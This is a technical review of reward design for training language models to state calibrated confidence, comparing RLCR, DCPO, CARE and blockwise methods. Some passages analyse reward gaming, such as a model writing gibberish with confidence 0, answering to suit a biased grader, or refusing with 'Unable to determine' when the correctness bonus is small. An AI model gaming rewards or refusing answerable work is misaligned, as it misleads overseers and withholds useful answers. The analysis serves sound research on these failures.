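q = p/(1 + c), where c = 0.06p(1 − p)/(0.15 + 0.25p).

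The best q is slightly below p, by less than 0.03. For p = 0.7, the model should state q = 0.67 and r = 0.58. The calibration incentive therefore narrowly fails. The correctness incentive holds, because at the best q and r a right answer never earns less than a wrong one.

Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on six unfamiliar datasets. Accuracy averaged 47.3%, compared with 46.0% for RLCR, and ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.20. Most of the improvement in ECE came from the penalty on r for wrong answers, which reduced ECE to 0.15 without the other term. That penalty alone leaves q = p optimal, since the model can state r = 0. The improvement must therefore come from how training changed the model, perhaps by making it more likely to write low numbers, or from chance differences between runs.

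The table lists the best stated confidence for each reward and the result of both tests.

| Reward | Best stated confidence | Calibration incentive | Correctness incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEVA's linear term with its label reward | 1 if p > 0.4, otherwise 0 | No | Yes |
| a − \|q − a\| | 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0 | No | Yes, but flat up to p = 0.5 |
| PPO-M | High if the response is more likely chosen than rejected, otherwise low | No | Depends on the reward model |
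| PPO-C, w = 2 | 1 if the expected score is above average, otherwise 0 | No | Yes, but flat below the average |
| Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | p | Yes | Yes |
| Brier weight 1/3 | p | Yes | Yes |
| Margin-separated | β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)) | Only if β₁ = β₂ | Yes |
| RLMF | (p + 12s)/13 | Only if s = p | Yes if s = p, but can fail otherwise |
| RL-ARC | Up to 0.03 below p | Narrowly fails | Yes |

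## What the guarantee assumes

RLCR's reward makes it optimal to give the best available answer with honest confidence. The proof takes the model's knowledge as given and assumes that the grader is always correct, that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the model can state any confidence from 0 to 1. Real training departs from all of these conditions, sometimes enough to change which behaviour earns the most reward.

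### Choosing between ways of reasoning

Damani and colleagues' theorem assumes that each possible answer has a fixed chance of being right. This describes a model that has finished thinking and only has to pick an answer. But training also changes how the model thinks, and the reward can be higher for a way of thinking that gets fewer answers right. The example below is a new calculation from V(p) = p², not a published result.

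Suppose a model has room for only one of two methods on a hard problem. (Damani and colleagues capped responses at 1,536 tokens for HotpotQA, so a model can run out of room.) Method A is a quick estimate whose answer always has probability p = 0.5 of being correct. Method B is a full derivation with a check. Half the time the check succeeds and p is 0.9. Otherwise the model runs out of room and can only make a poor guess, with p = 0.05. The model always states its confidence honestly.

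| Method | Final p | Accuracy | Expected RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.05, equally often | 47.5% | 0.41 |

A plain correctness reward favours A, but RLCR pays over 60% more for B. The reason is that V is convex, so the average of V(0.9) and V(0.05) is higher than V at the average of 0.9 and 0.05. For RLCR the difference is exactly the variance of p:

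average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p.

Method B gets 0.23 from accuracy and 0.18 from the variance, while Method A gets 0.25 from accuracy and nothing from the variance. Forecasters call this kind of spread "resolution", and it measures how far a forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

For every reward that makes honesty the only optimum, V is strictly convex, so there is always some method with a wide spread of p that earns more than a slightly more accurate method with no spread. A straight-line V would be the exception, but then f(q) − g(q) is the same at every q, and the calibration incentive requires f and g to be constant, so the reward ignores stated confidence.

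A developer can still choose how much accuracy to give up for resolution. With a correctness bonus of 1 and a Brier weight of k, method A earns more than method B when k is below about 0.14. At k = 1/3, B is still ahead, by 0.45 to 0.42. Under the Brier-log hybrid, B earns 0.34 and A earns 0.15. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies the related question of which proper scoring rule most encourages human experts to gather costly information before they report.

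*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) includes a lemma that a better-informed forecaster has a higher expected score under any strictly proper rule. This preference for resolution is harmless in ordinary forecasting because gathering more weather data, for example, does not change the chance of rain. But a language model's method determines both how much the model knows about its answer and how often the answer is right, so the model can give up right answers to know better whether each answer is right.

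Whether that is a fault depends on how people use the answers. Over 100 questions, method A gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers and no way to tell them apart. With method B, a user can keep the 50 confident answers, 45 right and 5 wrong, and discard the rest. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, A's answers are worth 50 − 50c and the ones kept from B are worth 45 − 5c, so B is better when c exceeds 1/9. For most uses in which someone can check or discard doubtful answers, the lost accuracy is worth accepting in order to know when the model is right. It is a loss if people will use every answer whatever its confidence, as in an exam with no penalty for errors.

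The conflict exists only because the model's abilities are limited. A method that always ended at p = 1 would beat both A and B under any of these rewards. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about questions with a single right option, where putting all probability on that option optimizes both the Brier score and expected correctness. Differences between the trained models therefore come from limited training and capacity.

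### When the grader makes mistakes

The reward depends on the grade, which is not always the truth. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. An answer with p = 0.8 then passes with probability

0.9 · 0.8 + 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.73,

and the model does best by stating 0.73. In general, if the grader accepts a share ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₁ of right ones, the best stated confidence is

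ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)p.

With the rates above, a model should state 0.90 for an answer that is certainly right and 0.05 for one that is certainly wrong. It understates its confidence when p is above one third and overstates it when p is below. A test that uses the same grader would not reveal this, because the model's confidence would match the grades perfectly.

Tan and colleagues mention this kind of bias as a limitation of their work. It affects stated confidence differently from accuracy. If the error rates ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, the answer most likely to be right is also the most likely to pass, so the correctness reward still favors it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, shows that such errors shrink the training signal for correctness by the factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), they mostly slow down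 training on correctness alone and do not change where it ends, although accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting right ones. For stated confidence, the errors change which number earns the best expected score, so longer training brings the model closer to the wrong number.

A developer who knows both rates can reverse the formula: (0.73 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.8. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a similar correction to measure the calibration of classifiers on partly mislabelled data. It estimates the true accuracy in each confidence bin from the measured accuracy. This requires only the average rate of label errors in the bin, which is much easier to find than the individual wrong labels.

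Real graders make more mistakes on some answers than on others. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find such mistakes in mathematics graders without a human judge. The method rewrites correct answers and counts an error whenever the grader rejects a rewrite that keeps the meaning or accepts one that changes it. One grader allowed a fixed relative error, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Training with this grader would reward a model for stating nearly full confidence in a count of about 25,000, even when the last digit may be wrong.

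Uneven grading errors can also break the correctness incentive. Suppose a grader rejects an invented 30% of right answers that contain words and none that are plain numbers. If a model has a worded answer with a 0.8 probability of being right and a numerical one with a 0.7 probability, the worded answer passes with probability 0.56 and the numerical one with probability 0.7. The model then does best by giving the numerical answer, although it is less likely to be right. This pattern is realistic. *TinyV* (2025) found that a high proportion of right answers to the mathematics problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified were marked wrong, mostly because of differences in language, formatting and notation.

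Damani and colleagues found that grader errors could make training unstable on Big-Math, a dataset of over 250,000 problems. They therefore kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. They also dropped problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved more than 70% of the time, which left 15,000. The assumption of a correct grader therefore nearly holds for their results on mathematics.

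The assumption holds less well for HotpotQA, where Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly. This rejects right answers that are worded differently. On four of the six unfamiliar datasets, another language model judged the answers, presumably more leniently. A model trained on exact matches should seem underconfident when a more lenient judge grades its answers. But they found that the RLCR model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so other errors must have outweighed this one.

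### Partial credit and several acceptable answers

Many tasks have grades between right and wrong. A program might pass a share s of its tests, for example. The obvious way to extend RLCR is to put s in place of a, which gives a reward of s − (q − s)². If m is the expected grade, the expected reward is

m − (q − m)² − variance of s.

The best stated confidence is m, which is now the expected grade rather than the probability of being right. The variance term causes a worse problem. A program that is certain to pass exactly 40% of the tests has an expected reward of 0.40. A program that has a 0.6 probability of passing all the tests, and otherwise passes none, has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. The first program gets the higher expected reward, despite its lower expected grade, because its grade is easier to predict.

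This has a simple repair. The trainer can pay the share s of the reward for a right answer and the remaining share of the reward for a wrong one:

s · f(q) + (1 − s) · g(q) = 2qs − q².

If the expected grade is m and the stated confidence is q, the expected reward is m² − (q − m)². Stating m is therefore optimal, and a higher expected grade always earns more. The two programs now earn 0.16 and 0.36. When the grade s can only be 0 or 1, this reward is the same as RLCR's.

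Another solution is to set a pass mark, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did for word overlap with the accepted answers. The theorem then applies to the chance of passing, but the model gets no extra reward for improving an answer that already passes.

The theorem still holds if a question has several acceptable answers and the model gives one answer, with p as the chance that this answer is acceptable. But a doctor may want several possible diagnoses. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to give K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the K Brier penalties. Each answer therefore has a bonus of 1 and a Brier weight of 1/K, which is within the limit of 1. The model does best by listing the K answers most likely to be right and stating each chance honestly. When only one answer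 can be right, Puri and colleagues also require the confidences to add up to at most 1, which honest confidences do anyway.

They tested this with K = 3 on DDXPlus, a dataset of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. One response from the new method contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 across three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis on the new method's list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. On a set of programming problems, the new method did better on both measures.

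Open-ended questions also allow many wordings of one answer. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model trained with RLCR stated different confidences in responses that gave the same answer. These differences may be justified, since one response may have reached the answer by a careful derivation and another by a guess. They also found that the confidence varied for a single fixed answer, which is harder to justify. Damani and colleagues had reported only small variation of this kind in their model.

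Yu and colleagues work out a model's confidence from how much several sampled responses to a question agree in meaning, instead of asking the model to state it. They reward right answers for agreeing with the other responses and wrong answers for disagreeing. This agreement reward has the same weakness as a scoring rule used alone, because a set of wrong answers that all differ earns as much as a set of identical right answers. When they trained on it alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%. Combined with a correctness reward, it gave the Llama model an average ECE of 0.11 on four datasets, compared with 0.16 for RLCR. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which used 16 responses per question while RLCR used one.

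### Whether "not enough information" is a right answer

Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of their HotpotQA training questions. Their grader compared every reply with the original answer, so it marked "Not enough information" wrong even where that might seem the best reply. Under RLCR, a model should guess and state a low confidence on such questions, since a guess earns p² on average and a refusal earns at most 0.

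If the grader accepted "not enough information" whenever a paragraph was missing, it would score that reply like any other answer, with p equal to the chance that something is missing. A model that gave this reply to every training question with a confidence of 2/3 would earn 0.44 on average. The reply could also displace useful answers. If a model is 95% sure that a paragraph is missing but has a 60% chance of knowing the answer anyway, it earns 0.90 for saying that there is not enough information and 0.36 for answering. The stated confidence of 0.95 would then describe the evidence supplied, and the user would not see an answer that was probably right. Tan and colleagues leave open which of the two conventions is better.

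A third option is to give abstentions a fixed reward. Since an honest attempt has an expected reward of p² under RLCR, a reward of t² makes abstaining better exactly when p is below t. To have the model abstain below 0.3, the developer would set this reward to 0.09. The model states no confidence when it abstains, so the reward does not affect honesty about the answers it does give. The grader must be able to recognise an abstention.

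The convention also affects how researchers compare methods. Yu and colleagues trained a Mistral model with the method from *Rewarding Doubt* and counted every refusal as wrong. The model declined to answer 34.5% of HotpotQA questions and 27.6% of those in NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was about 25%, the same as the untrained model's, but on NQ-Open it was 19%, compared with 42% for the untrained model. The drop on NQ-Open is surprisingly large for a method that does not train the answer, even though the answer and the confidence share weights.

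### A limited set of confidence values

Models usually state confidence on a fixed scale, such as whole percentages, so the best allowed value is one of the two on either side of p. Under the Brier score it is always the nearer one, because stating q instead of p adds (q − p)² to the expected loss. Under other rules, the more distant value can be better. On the 0-to-10 scale in *Rewarding Doubt*, p = 0.96 is closer to 10 than to 9, but the logarithmic score makes 9 the better choice.

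Rounding the stated confidence lowers the expected reward only slightly under the Brier score. On a scale of tenths, the rounding error is at most 0.05, which lowers the expected reward by at most 0.0025. The incentive to be correct also remains, except near zero, where V becomes flat. A model with p below 0.05 does best by stating 0, and it then receives 0 whether or not the answer is right. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, V would be flat up to p = 0.25. A developer who trains on very hard questions should therefore use a fine scale near zero or leave out the value 0.

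Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, proved a similar result for supervised training. Their model answers a question and then writes a whole number i from 0 to N, usually with N = 100, which stands for a confidence of i/N. Just before it writes the number, the model assigns a probability wᵢ to each possible value. The loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is

Σ wᵢ (a − i/N)².

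The expected loss is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write. Li and colleagues prove that it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest to p. An average confidence equal to p is not enough. If p = 0.7 and the model writes 60 half the time and 80 the other half, its expected loss is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 70. RLCR's confidence term has the same average, but reinforcement learning estimates it from the values the model samples.

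Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA using a loss with the same optimum for all three. ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer therefore cannot predict from the proof how close training will come to that optimum.

In practice, models use far fewer values than the scale allows. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that, even after RLCR, stated confidences cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) describes the same tendency towards round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9.

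The Brier score only slightly rewards a model for giving different confidences to answers that differ in reliability. Suppose a model states 0.9 for 100 answers, half with a 0.98 probability of being correct and half with 0.82. It is perfectly calibrated, and stating the two probabilities separately would raise its average reward by only 0.0064. But a user who can tolerate errors in only 5% of answers would have to reject all 100, because 10% are wrong and the single value of 0.9 doesn't distinguish between them. If the model stated the two probabilities separately, the user could accept the more reliable half.

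Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured the largest share of answers a user could accept within this 5% limit, starting with the most confident. On three sets of mathematics problems, the share was 0.8% for RLCR and 42.4% for their own method, CARE, although both had 73.1% accuracy. CARE compares answers to different questions and finds the confidence threshold that would keep errors within a given limit. It then rewards right answers for being above the threshold and wrong answers for being below it. Two further terms reward the model for using a variety of confidence values.

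The threshold reward does not itself make it optimal to state confidence honestly. For a fixed threshold, a right answer earns more the higher its stated confidence, and a wrong answer loses exactly as much as a right one would gain. The best stated confidence is therefore 1 when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above one half, and 0 when it is below. CARE's improvement shows that a model can become much better at ranking its answers even when the main confidence term in its reward does not encourage calibration.

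## What training algorithms do to a proper reward

A proper reward determines which policy is best in expectation, but a training algorithm computes its updates from the rewards of a few sampled responses, not from the expected reward. The rules for computing these updates can change the confidence that training moves toward, or stop the model from reaching it.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

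GRPO calculates an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged, but the division can reverse it.

Suppose an answer is correct with probability p = 0.7, and a group consists of two responses that give this answer, one with confidence 0.8 and the other with 0.9. Both overstate p, so training should favour 0.8. Both responses get the same correctness reward, so their total rewards differ only in the Brier penalty. The table gives the advantage of the response that states 0.9.

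| | If the answer is right (70%) | If the answer is wrong (30%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subtracted only | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.015 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, a wrong answer counts against 0.9 almost six times as much as a right answer counts in its favour, and the average correctly favours 0.8. The division removes this difference in size, because two unequal numbers always lie one standard deviation from their average. Each right answer then favours the higher confidence by the same amount as each wrong answer favours the lower one, so the more frequent outcome determines which confidence training favours.

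The same happens in larger groups if the stated confidences are close together. The standard deviation of the rewards is then proportional to the size of the score's slope, so dividing by it leaves only the slope's sign. The average push on q is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, whatever the value of q. This drives q towards 1 when p is above one half and towards 0 when p is below, which minimizes the expected absolute distance |q − a|. Brier and logarithmic scores become almost indistinguishable after this division.

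In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict binary outcomes that are partly random, using synthetic data and real biological experiments. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, made the predictions overconfident. PPO did not, and neither did REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others but does not divide. Removing the division from GRPO restored calibration.

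The effect is strongest in their setting because every prediction in a group is scored against the same outcome. Mathematics questions come close to this when all the responses in a group give the same answer. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, most of the spread comes from the correctness reward, and dividing by the spread mainly changes how much weight the question gets. Some bias remains, because groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong have a smaller spread and so gain weight.

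Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel et al. also left it out when training a model to forecast real events. Anyone who puts RLCR's reward into a standard GRPO program without removing the division is no longer training on the reward the theorem describes.

### One advantage for the answer and the confidence

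GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose all four responses in a group are wrong, three with a stated confidence of 0.9 and one with 0. Under RLCR's reward they receive −0.81, −0.81, −0.81 and 0. The last response has an advantage of +0.61, so the update makes all of its tokens more likely, including the faulty reasoning. If all four responses are right, three with confidence 0.9 and one with 0.1, the update makes the fourth response's sound reasoning less likely.

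These errors in credit assignment are noise rather than bias. They cancel over many groups if the same reasoning is followed by high confidence in some samples and low confidence in others. But with eight responses per question and a limited number of training steps, they may not cancel enough.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy can conflict with calibration when a model is overconfident. For one question, let A be the model's accuracy over its possible responses and C its average confidence. They assume that right answers tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so training that makes right answers more likely also raises C. If C is already above A, however, calibration requires C to fall. They prove that the overlap between the two updates has the same sign as −Cov(a, q), where a is a response's correctness and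 q is its confidence. Under their assumption, this sign is negative.

The proof has a gap. It defines calibration error as the distance between C and A, but it treats A as fixed when it computes the update that reduces this error. In fact A rises too, and it rises faster. Suppose right answers carry an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Shifting one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to right ones raises A by 0.01 and C by only 0.001, so the overconfidence shrinks. With the squared gap (C − A)² as the error, the full calculation gives an overlap of

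2(C − A)(Var(a) − Cov(a, q)).

The covariance equals Var(a) times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the overlap is never negative when the model is overconfident. The conflict exists only if the trainer pulls confidence towards a target that stays fixed as accuracy improves.

Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), does not depend on the theorem. It works as follows:

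1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
2. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness.
3. The trainer computes a target for the confidence, which is the average of the response's own grade (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in its group.
4. The confidence tokens receive an advantage based only on −|q − target|.

The share of correct answers in a group of responses is a less noisy target for confidence than the grade of a single response. Used alone, though, it would set the same target for every response to a question, so training would not reward the model for being less confident in some of those answers than in others.

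DCPO doesn't use the score on stated confidence to train the answer tokens, so a model gains nothing by writing gibberish with confidence 0. *Rewarding Doubt* also prevents this, but by freezing the answer, while DCPO continues to train it. DCPO therefore doesn't need the condition on the correctness bonus, and it avoids RLCR's preference for reasoning methods whose success is easy to predict.

DCPO's confidence reward is not proper, however. Ma and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule would make average confidence match accuracy, but they train with the absolute distance between stated confidence and a target. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.7 and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a large group, the target is 0.85 for the 70% of responses that are right and 0.35 for the rest. The best confidence to state is the median target,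 0.85. In general, the best report is (1 + p)/2 when p is above one half and p/2 when it is below. If the distance were squared, the best report would be p. DCPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, sampling responses in groups of eight. Averaged over five sets of competition problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, and RLCR reached 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139. Using one advantage for the whole response in DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled the ECE to 0.258. Using only the group's share of right answers as the confidence target kept accuracy at 60.5% but raised the ECE to 0.209. Using only the response's own grade as the target lowered accuracy to 58.7% and gave an ECE of 0.138.

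RLCR's deficit came from the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, it scored 32.8%, while a model that also stated its confidence but was trained only on correctness scored 40.0%. On the easier MATH-500, RLCR scored 90.2% and the other model 88.0%. The honest value V(p) = p² could explain this pattern at least as well as a conflict between updates, because it offers little reward for improving answers that are unlikely to be right. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a few lucky answers could also account for much of the AIME gap.

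Two later papers repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B with their own training programs and test sets.

| Source of the comparison | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | DCPO accuracy | DCPO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five sets | 56.5% | 0.139 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, seven sets | 68.2% | 0.159 | 72.2% | 0.217 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, eight sets | 65.3% | 0.145 | 64.7% | 0.122 |

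DCPO was more accurate in two of the three comparisons and better calibrated in two, but only its inventors found both advantages together.

### Scoring each block against a fair baseline

Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, also assign credit separately to each block of text, and they keep the ordinary Brier score. The solution forms one block. The model's analysis of its own uncertainty and its stated confidence form a second, so the Brier score trains the analysis as well as the confidence.

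The difficulty is choosing what to compare each confidence score with. All solutions to a question start from the same prompt, so the group average is a fair baseline for them, but the confidence blocks start from different solutions. If a model states 0.8, its Brier penalty is 0.64 after a wrong solution and 0.04 after a right one. Comparing both penalties with the group average mostly measures which solution was right, which the confidence tokens could not affect.

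The ideal baseline would be the average score over many confidence blocks written after the same solution, but sampling those takes a lot of compute. Pavlenko and colleagues approximate it by splitting the group into right and wrong solutions and subtracting the subgroup's average from each confidence score, without dividing by the standard deviation. To check the approximation, they took 100 problems and sampled 32 confidence blocks after each fixed solution. The split baseline gave advantages closer to the ideal ones than the group or batch average did.

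Small subgroups introduce a separate bias. If a group contains a single wrong answer, that answer's score is its own baseline, so its advantage is zero and it cannot lower the model's confidence. More generally, n right answers count as only n − 1, and so do n wrong answers, so the rarer kind loses a larger share of its weight. For a question with p = 0.9 on which the model can't distinguish its right and wrong solutions, this raises the best stated confidence to about 0.93 in groups of 32 and 0.96 in groups of 8. Pavlenko and colleagues used groups of 32 and warn that rare outcomes make the baseline unreliable. Comparing each response only with the others in its subgroup would remove nearly all of the bias in groups of 32, where the best confidence would return to about 0.90. In groups of 8 it would still be about 0.945, because lone answers would still have no influence. Pavlenko and colleagues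 suggest pulling the subgroup average towards the group average, which would give lone answers some influence.

They compared the method with RLCR on three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model and test set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | Blockwise accuracy | Blockwise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct, MATH-500 | 68.7% | 0.059 | 67.9% | 0.030 |
| 7B Base, MATH-500 | 75.0% | 0.043 | 75.1% | 0.032 |
| 7B Base, AIME 2023–2025 | 9.4% | 0.092 | 9.5% | 0.126 |
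| 7B Instruct, MATH-500 | 78.6% | 0.031 | 77.3% | 0.040 |
| 7B Instruct, AIME 2023–2025 | 11.9% | 0.132 | 12.9% | 0.096 |

Neither method is clearly better. Separate credit therefore did not recover any lost accuracy here, probably because RLCR had lost little. Errors in a shared advantage can average out more over groups of 32 than over the groups of 8 used for DCPO, which would explain why Ma and colleagues saw a larger benefit. The models and training data also differ, so group size is only a likely explanation.

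The choice of baseline affected both calibration and accuracy. For the 3B model, ECE was 0.099 with raw Brier scores and no baseline, and 0.069 with the group average as the baseline. For the 7B Instruct model, using the group average reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 89.1% to 82.4%.

### Confidence values the model never tries

Reinforcement learning strengthens only the outputs a model samples, so a model that starts with a narrow range of confidence values can stay within that range.

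*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* finds that models start with a narrow range of stated confidence. Three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) each answered every problem in DeepScaleR, a large mathematics dataset, ten times. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. The paper calls this starting distribution the confidence prior.

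A short calculation shows why the cluster persists. Let the model state value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, let uᵢ be the expected reward for stating it, and let J be the average reward over all values. The slope of J with respect to the score that the network assigns to cᵢ before converting scores into probabilities is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

The factor πᵢ makes the probability of a rarely stated value grow slowly, however good the value is. For example, an answer might have p = 0.3 while the model states 0.9 in 99% of samples and 0.3 in the rest. Under the Brier score, 0.3 earns 0.36 more on average than 0.9, but its slope is 0.0036. If the model stated each value half the time, the slope would be 0.09, or 25 times as large. When the model states 0.9 in 99% of samples, a group of eight samples has less than an 8% chance of including 0.3 at all.

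The optimum is unchanged, and a long enough run could still reach it, but in practice the runs were too short. When the paper trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, DCPO and a third method, the eight responses to a question contained fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The models were shifting the few confidence values they used towards the average accuracy instead of learning to give wrong answers lower confidence. The RLCR model's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

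RLCR worked somewhat better than this account suggests. The model learned to rank its answers better, with its average AUROC over eight mathematics test sets rising from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after.

The remedy is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT:

1. The untrained model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each response gets a target confidence, the average of its own grade and the model's success rate on that question. This target replaces the number the model wrote.
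3. The trainer picks equally many responses for each of the 100 possible targets between 0 and 1, so that low confidence is as common as high.
4. The model learns to write the confidence in every response, but learns the reasoning and answer only from right responses.

Balancing the targets is necessary because 61% of them are exactly 0 or 1. Balancing greatly overrepresents answers with targets near 0.5, but in the paper's experiments calibration was about as good with it as without it. On its own, the supervised stage lowered the average ECE on the eight mathematics sets from 0.34 to 0.14, about as far as RLCR did, but unevenly. On GSM8K, the model got 94.6% of answers right but had an ECE of 0.31. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.054 of that ECE, which is the error rate, so the model was badly underconfident.

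Reinforcement learning then corrected the confidence values. With RLCR's reward after CalibSFT, ECE on GSM8K was 0.03. Average ECE over the eight mathematics sets was 0.086, compared with 0.145 for RLCR alone, and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight sets of general questions, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Average accuracy rose slightly on both groups of sets. The number of distinct confidence values per question roughly doubled during training. DCPO and three other methods also improved. Across all five methods and sixteen datasets, ECE improved in 61 of 80 cases.

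The gain required many responses, over 1.8 million in the first step alone. It was smaller when the model had fewer confidence values to choose from. With only "low", "medium" and "high", ECE on the mathematics sets fell from 0.177 to 0.159.

These experiments contain another source of bias. The RLCR and DCPO runs used dynamic sampling, which discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. This saves computation, since such groups say nothing about how to improve accuracy, but it also changes the grades from which the model learns its confidence. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the share of right answers among the groups of size G that survive is

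(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G).

For p = 0.95 and G = 8, the trainer throws away two thirds of the groups because every answer in them is right, and the best confidence to state on the remainder is 0.85. For p = 0.05, it is 0.15. DCPO's results are consistent with such a bias toward 0.5. Its model got 94.6% of GSM8K right but had an ECE of 0.092, more than overconfidence alone could produce. Dynamic sampling suits a correctness reward, but a trainer who scores confidence should keep the uniform groups, at least for the confidence part of the update.

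### The cost of a rare confident error

The penalty for a wrong answer given with near-certainty is at most 1 under the Brier score, but 6.9 under a logarithmic score with probabilities clipped at 0.001. Developers might prefer the Brier score because the logarithmic score's rare, large penalties make training noisy, even where both rewards have the same optimum.

The table is for an answer with p = 0.98 and a model that states a confidence of 0.999. It uses the Brier and logarithmic scores as rewards, without any correctness bonus.

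| Score | If right | If wrong | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.000001 | −0.998 | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| Logarithmic, clipped at 0.001 | −0.001 | −6.908 | −0.139 | 0.935 |

The logarithmic score has 48 times the variance of the Brier score, so its standard deviation is about 7 times as large. But its incentive to correct the mistake is 114 times as large: lowering the stated confidence from 0.999 to 0.98 improves the expected Brier score by 0.00036 and the expected logarithmic score by 0.041. Relative to the size of that improvement, the logarithmic score is less noisy in this example.

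The slope of any smooth proper score with respect to the stated confidence q, after an outcome a, is a − q multiplied by a factor that depends only on q. The factor is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic score. At any given confidence, the two slopes therefore have the same noise relative to their average, but they weight confidences differently. The logarithmic slope is twice as large as the Brier slope at q = 0.5 and 500 times as large at q = 0.999, so a few near-certain answers can dominate a batch under the logarithmic score.

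Absolute variance matters more when the answer and the stated confidence share an advantage, because the noise then also affects the updates to the reasoning. With a bonus of 1, the total reward in the example has a variance of 0.078 under the Brier score and 1.2 under the clipped logarithmic score. But even without noise, this logarithmic score requires a bonus of 6.9 to preserve the correctness incentive. With that bonus, and the whole reward divided by 6.9, the variance is also 0.078. Most of the logarithmic score's apparent disadvantage therefore comes from using too small a bonus.

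The closest experimental test is by Pavlenko and colleagues. They first combined a clipped logarithmic score with an equally weighted correctness term in a single reward, and the model often learned to refuse. In one example, it wrote that it was unfamiliar with an equation in two integers, answered "Unable to determine" and stated a confidence of 0.001. The theory predicts this failure when the bonus is small, so the result is not evidence about variance.

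When each score was applied only to the confidence block, where refusing brings no benefit, the 7B Base model reached 75.1% on MATH-500 after 512 steps with the Brier score and 69.7% with the logarithmic score. Both runs had an ECE of about 0.03. After 1,024 steps, the logarithmic run had reached 76.7% with the same ECE, so the logarithmic score slowed the gain in accuracy but did no lasting harm.

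Variance might explain the delay, but so might the larger advantages that a logarithmic score produces, which give the confidence block more influence over the weights it shares with the solution. A run with the logarithmic score scaled down would distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one. Ma and colleagues found that the size of updates fluctuated more under RLCR than under DCPO, but neither method uses a logarithmic score. None of these experiments isolates variance as a reason to prefer the Brier score. *Rewarding Doubt* is evidence against a strong version of the claim, since its model became well calibrated with a clipped logarithmic score.

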